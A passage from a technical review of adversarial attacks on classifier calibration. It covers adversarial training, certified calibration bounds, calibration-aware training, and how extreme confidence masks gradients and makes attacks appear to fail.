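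Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. Starting from a confidence of about 0.9, it took 8.5 queries on average to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten points. The softmax function explains part of this difference. With two classes, going from 0.9 to 0.8 requires a change of 0.81 in the logit difference, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 requires a change of 2.40.

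### How adversarially trained networks fare

Obadinma and colleagues also ran the maximum miscalibration attack on adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. The table gives ECE before and after the attack. Caltech-101 contains photographs of objects, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.052 → 0.606 | 0.035 → 0.431 |
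| Caltech-101 | 0.035 → 0.397 | 0.038 → 0.079 |
| GTSRB | 0.019 → 0.419 | 0.017 → 0.160 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets, but on CIFAR-100 the attack still raised ECE more than tenfold. ECE rose much less for two CIFAR-100 networks from RobustBench, from 0.137 to 0.248 and from 0.190 to 0.209. However, both were poorly calibrated before the attack, and Obadinma and colleagues consider them unsuitable for tasks that depend on calibration.

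Training on calibration attacks did worse than ordinary adversarial training, with post-attack ECEs of 0.504, 0.264 and 0.324 on the three datasets. This may be because the attacked training images never cross a class boundary, so training does less to keep the boundary away from them. Temperature scaling lowered the CIFAR-100 network's clean ECE to 0.034 but didn't protect it from the attack, after which its ECE was 0.643.

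Ledda and colleagues asked more generally whether adversarial training protects against attacks on uncertainty. Every such attack raises confidence, lowers it, or does either depending on the image, so the researchers measured the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could produce on each image. They called the difference the uncertainty span.

Their argument starts from their two-class result that adversarial training pulls probabilities towards one half. With two classes, entropy is highest at the class boundary, so a network that keeps attacked images away from the boundary also limits how uncertain an attack can make it. They also argue that a network that starts out uncertain is harder to make confident. This step is weaker, because a high starting entropy doesn't limit how far it can fall.

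They tested 23 RobustBench networks on 8,000 images per dataset, using 150 steps of PGD at the usual ℓ∞ radii. One attack pushed the output towards full confidence in the predicted class, and the other towards equal probabilities for all classes. The table averages the networks' signed calibration errors, written here as confidence minus accuracy. It leaves out one CIFAR-10 network because they considered its gradients unreliable.

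| Networks | Underconfidence attack | Clean | Overconfidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (14) | −0.30 | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| ImageNet, ResNets (4) | −0.18 | −0.06 | +0.19 |
| ImageNet, Swin and ConvNeXt (4) | −0.27 | −0.17 | −0.03 |

The overconfidence attack brought mean confidence closer to accuracy in all 14 CIFAR-10 networks because they started out so underconfident. The ImageNet ResNets did not start out that underconfident, and the attack made them clearly overconfident. Ledda and colleagues conclude that existing robust networks can replace a special defence against uncertainty attacks, but their tables include no ordinarily trained networks for comparison. Each attack also moves all predictions in the same direction, so the signed errors could be much smaller than the ECE under a maximum miscalibration attack.

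The uncertainty span also favours underconfident networks. In the two-class Gaussian example with a radius of 0.5, an attack on an input at x = 1 can move confidence between 0.73 and 0.95 after standard training, and between 0.62 and 0.82 after adversarial training. These ranges are almost equally wide, but the entropy spans are 0.39 and 0.19, because entropy is nearly flat around a probability of 0.5. A very high temperature would shrink the span almost to zero without making the network more robust. Underconfidence may also explain why a ResNet-18 with only 52.5% robust accuracy had the smallest span among the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, since it was underconfident by 0.39 on clean images.

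*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks under four attacks that keep the predicted class. Two attacks target the probability of the predicted class, and two target the probability of the true class. The table gives ECE with equal-mass bins, at a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

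| Network | No attack | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.052 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.207 | 0.256 | 0.119 | 0.256 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.237 | 0.472 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 0.090 | 0.135 | 0.009 | 0.135 |

Adversarial training made ECE much less sensitive to attack on both datasets. But on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had the higher ECE under its worst attack, because its clean ECE was already 0.207. Raising its confidence improved its calibration, as it did for the networks Ledda and colleagues tested.

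Other results are less favourable to adversarial training. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that perturbations aimed at entropy exploited an adversarially trained model's poor calibration, although the model was nominally robust to standard attacks. Ledda and colleagues also tried to make images from unfamiliar classes pass as familiar ones. In six robust CIFAR-10 networks, the attack reduced the AUC for separating the two groups by entropy from 0.82–0.84 to 0.35–0.68.

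Two papers from 2026 extend these attacks to other kinds of model. *The Confidence Trap* studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Even minimal gradient-based changes often flip the label in these networks, so changing only the confidence requires a new kind of attack. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* describes an attack that reverses a confidence signal without changing the model's answer. This attack requires access to the model's internals and a separate perturbation for each input, and it doesn't transfer between models.

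### Certified calibration

A failed attack doesn't rule out a stronger one, so Emde and colleagues looked for bounds that cover every perturbation within an ℓ2 radius. They start from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the results. For each image, this gives a radius within which the prediction cannot change and an interval from $l$ to $u$ that the confidence cannot leave. (Both hold with high probability, since they depend on random samples.)

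The Brier score is easy to bound. For the predicted class alone, it is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so the worst case has the lowest permitted confidence in every correct prediction and the highest in every wrong one:

$$\frac1N\Big[\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-l_n)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n^2\Big]$$

These confidences don't always maximise ECE, because the calibration errors of correct and wrong predictions in the same bin partly cancel. Suppose half of the predictions are correct, with confidence between 0.62 and 0.75, and half are wrong, with confidence between 0.50 and 0.65. The Brier score is worst when the correct predictions have confidence 0.62 and the wrong ones have 0.65. With ten equal-width bins, all predictions then share a bin, and the ECE is 0.135. Lowering the confidence of the wrong predictions to 0.59 moves them to the next bin down and raises the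 ECE to 0.485.

Finding the highest ECE therefore means choosing both a bin and a confidence for each prediction. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it numerically. The solver can miss the true maximum, so its result, called the approximate certified calibration error, estimates the worst case but doesn't guarantee it. This estimate was up to about 0.2 higher than the value they found by gradient ascent on a smooth version of ECE.

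Both measures cover only images whose predictions the method can certify at the chosen radius, so values at different radii describe different sets of images.

### Adversarial calibration training

Emde and colleagues then used the same ideas in training. Adversarial calibration training still minimises cross-entropy, but on training images perturbed to worsen calibration. The Brier version finds perturbations that maximise the Brier score. The calibration-error version maximises ECE over a whole batch. It updates the perturbations and bin assignments together because an image's effect on ECE depends on which others share its bin.

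They fine-tuned adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks for ten epochs with each version. The table gives the lowest approximate certified calibration error among networks whose certified accuracy was within three percentage points of the best. Certified accuracy is the share of predictions that are provably correct under attack.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Adversarial training | Brier version | Calibration-error version |
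|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 | 0.272 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.521 | 0.471 |

The gains were below 0.01 at the two smaller radii but reached 0.08 at a radius of 0.5 and 0.09 at a radius of 1. The calibration-error version also improved the certified Brier score at a radius of 1 from 0.363 to 0.249. Selection may account for some of the gains, because Emde and colleagues tried 16 settings of each new method on every starting network. But fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial training did not match the new methods. The effects on ImageNet were marginal.

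Even the improved values are high, with an estimated worst case above 0.4 at the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Actual attacks may do less damage because the certified intervals can be wider than the range an attacker can reach.

*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on images that a network classifies correctly but with very low confidence. Two of the paper's comparison tables are blank, so its evidence is too incomplete to rely on.

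### When extreme confidence makes attacks fail

Miscalibration can also make a network look robust when it isn't. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found this in text classifiers. Attacks on text replace words or characters, usually choosing each change by its effect on the predicted probabilities. If the confidence is almost exactly 1 for every input, or almost exactly one half with two classes, the probabilities hardly change, so the search gets little information about which replacements to make.

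Raina and colleagues first created this attack-blocking confidence deliberately, by applying an extreme temperature to an ordinary film-review classifier. It also arose by accident in adversarial training methods that rescale the gradient to a fixed length. This rescaling probably keeps the logits growing, since the gradient no longer shrinks as the loss approaches zero. One such method, DDi-AT, gave a mean confidence above 0.999 on both clean and attacked texts.

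They then adjusted the temperature in copies of the classifiers, attacked those copies, and tested the original classifiers on the resulting texts. They chose the temperature either by ordinary temperature scaling on validation data or by searching for the value that made the attack most successful. The table gives accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that changes characters.

| Classifier | Clean | Original temperature | Calibrated temperature | Best temperature for the attack |
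|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 20.1% | – | – |
| Ordinary, made overconfident | 89.0% | 65.6% | 21.6% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary, made underconfident | 89.0% | 32.2% | 31.5% | 22.0% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 66.7% | 22.9% | 22.3% |
| PGD training, rescaled gradients | 88.6% | 67.0% | 25.7% | – |

Nearly all the apparent robustness disappeared. PGD training without gradient rescaling reached 26.1% accuracy under the same attack, so rescaling had added no real robustness. Temperature scaling was not enough for the underconfident classifier. Raina and colleagues suggest that its fitted temperature has to lie between 0 and 1, a narrow range that is hard to search with gradient descent.

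Dividing all logits by the same positive temperature preserves their order, so it does not change which inputs, clean or perturbed, a classifier gets wrong. The same perturbations still cause errors, and the temperature only affects whether a particular search finds them.

Raising the temperature during training did improve robustness. When Raina and colleagues trained with a temperature of 200, accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack rose from 21.1% to 35.2%, even with the attack's temperature calibrated. Training at a high temperature changes the weights, so it can change which inputs the classifier gets wrong.

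### Checking an attack before reading ECE

Image classifiers can block PGD in the same way. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $p_i$ its probability and $y$ the true class. As $p_y$ approaches 1, every coefficient approaches zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a margin above about 17 can round $p_y$ to exactly 1, and a margin above about 100 can round the other probabilities to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel value and PGD was ineffective, but simply dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work much better.

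Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence on scale:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The denominator is the largest logit minus the third largest. For a cat image with logits of 3, 1 and 0, the loss is −2/3, and multiplying all the logits by a thousand doesn't change it. The same scaling would reduce cross-entropy from 0.17 to zero.

The image-masking method in *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) strongly resisted standard gradient attacks but had almost zero accuracy under the PGD variant that uses the DLR loss. This loss requires a third logit, so two-class networks need a modified version. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) used one on ballot classifiers that often output exactly 0 and 1 and had looked robust because their gradients were zero.

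A blocked attack distorts ECE as well as accuracy. A word-replacement attack called PWWS left DDi-AT with an apparent accuracy of 61.1% and a mean confidence of 0.999, a gap of 0.39. Accuracy was 23.1% when the attack's temperature was calibrated. If confidence stayed the same, the gap would be 0.77, so the blocked attack would have hidden about half of the calibration error.

An adversarial ECE is therefore useful only once an attack that is insensitive to logit scale has confirmed the robust accuracy. AutoAttack includes such an attack. At the final checkpoint of the 200-epoch run in *Soften to Defend*, accuracy was only 1.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, a smaller difference than at the best checkpoint. Growing logits were evidently not blocking PGD, so the late rise in ECE is not a result of failed attacks. Lu and colleagues plot ECE and robust accuracy together under AutoAttack,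 which makes the comparison easy.

An attack that is unaffected by a constant scaling of the logits can still fail if the scale changes between queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that multiplies the logits by a new random number at every query, which misleads attacks that compare scores between queries. The scaling doesn't change the model's predictions, so the same perturbations still fool it. An attacker who sees all the class probabilities could cancel the random factor by taking ratios of differences between log-probabilities, much as the DLR loss does.

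Extreme confidence can also block calibration attacks, so they need the same check. An attack that lowers confidence by raising the cross-entropy of the predicted class has the same vanishing gradient as PGD. Ledda and colleagues' underconfidence attack avoids this by targeting equal probabilities for all classes. The derivative of its loss with respect to the logit of class $i$ is $p_i - 1/K$, where $p_i$ is the class's predicted probability and $K$ is the number of classes. When a ten-class network is completely confident, this derivative is 0.9 for the predicted class.
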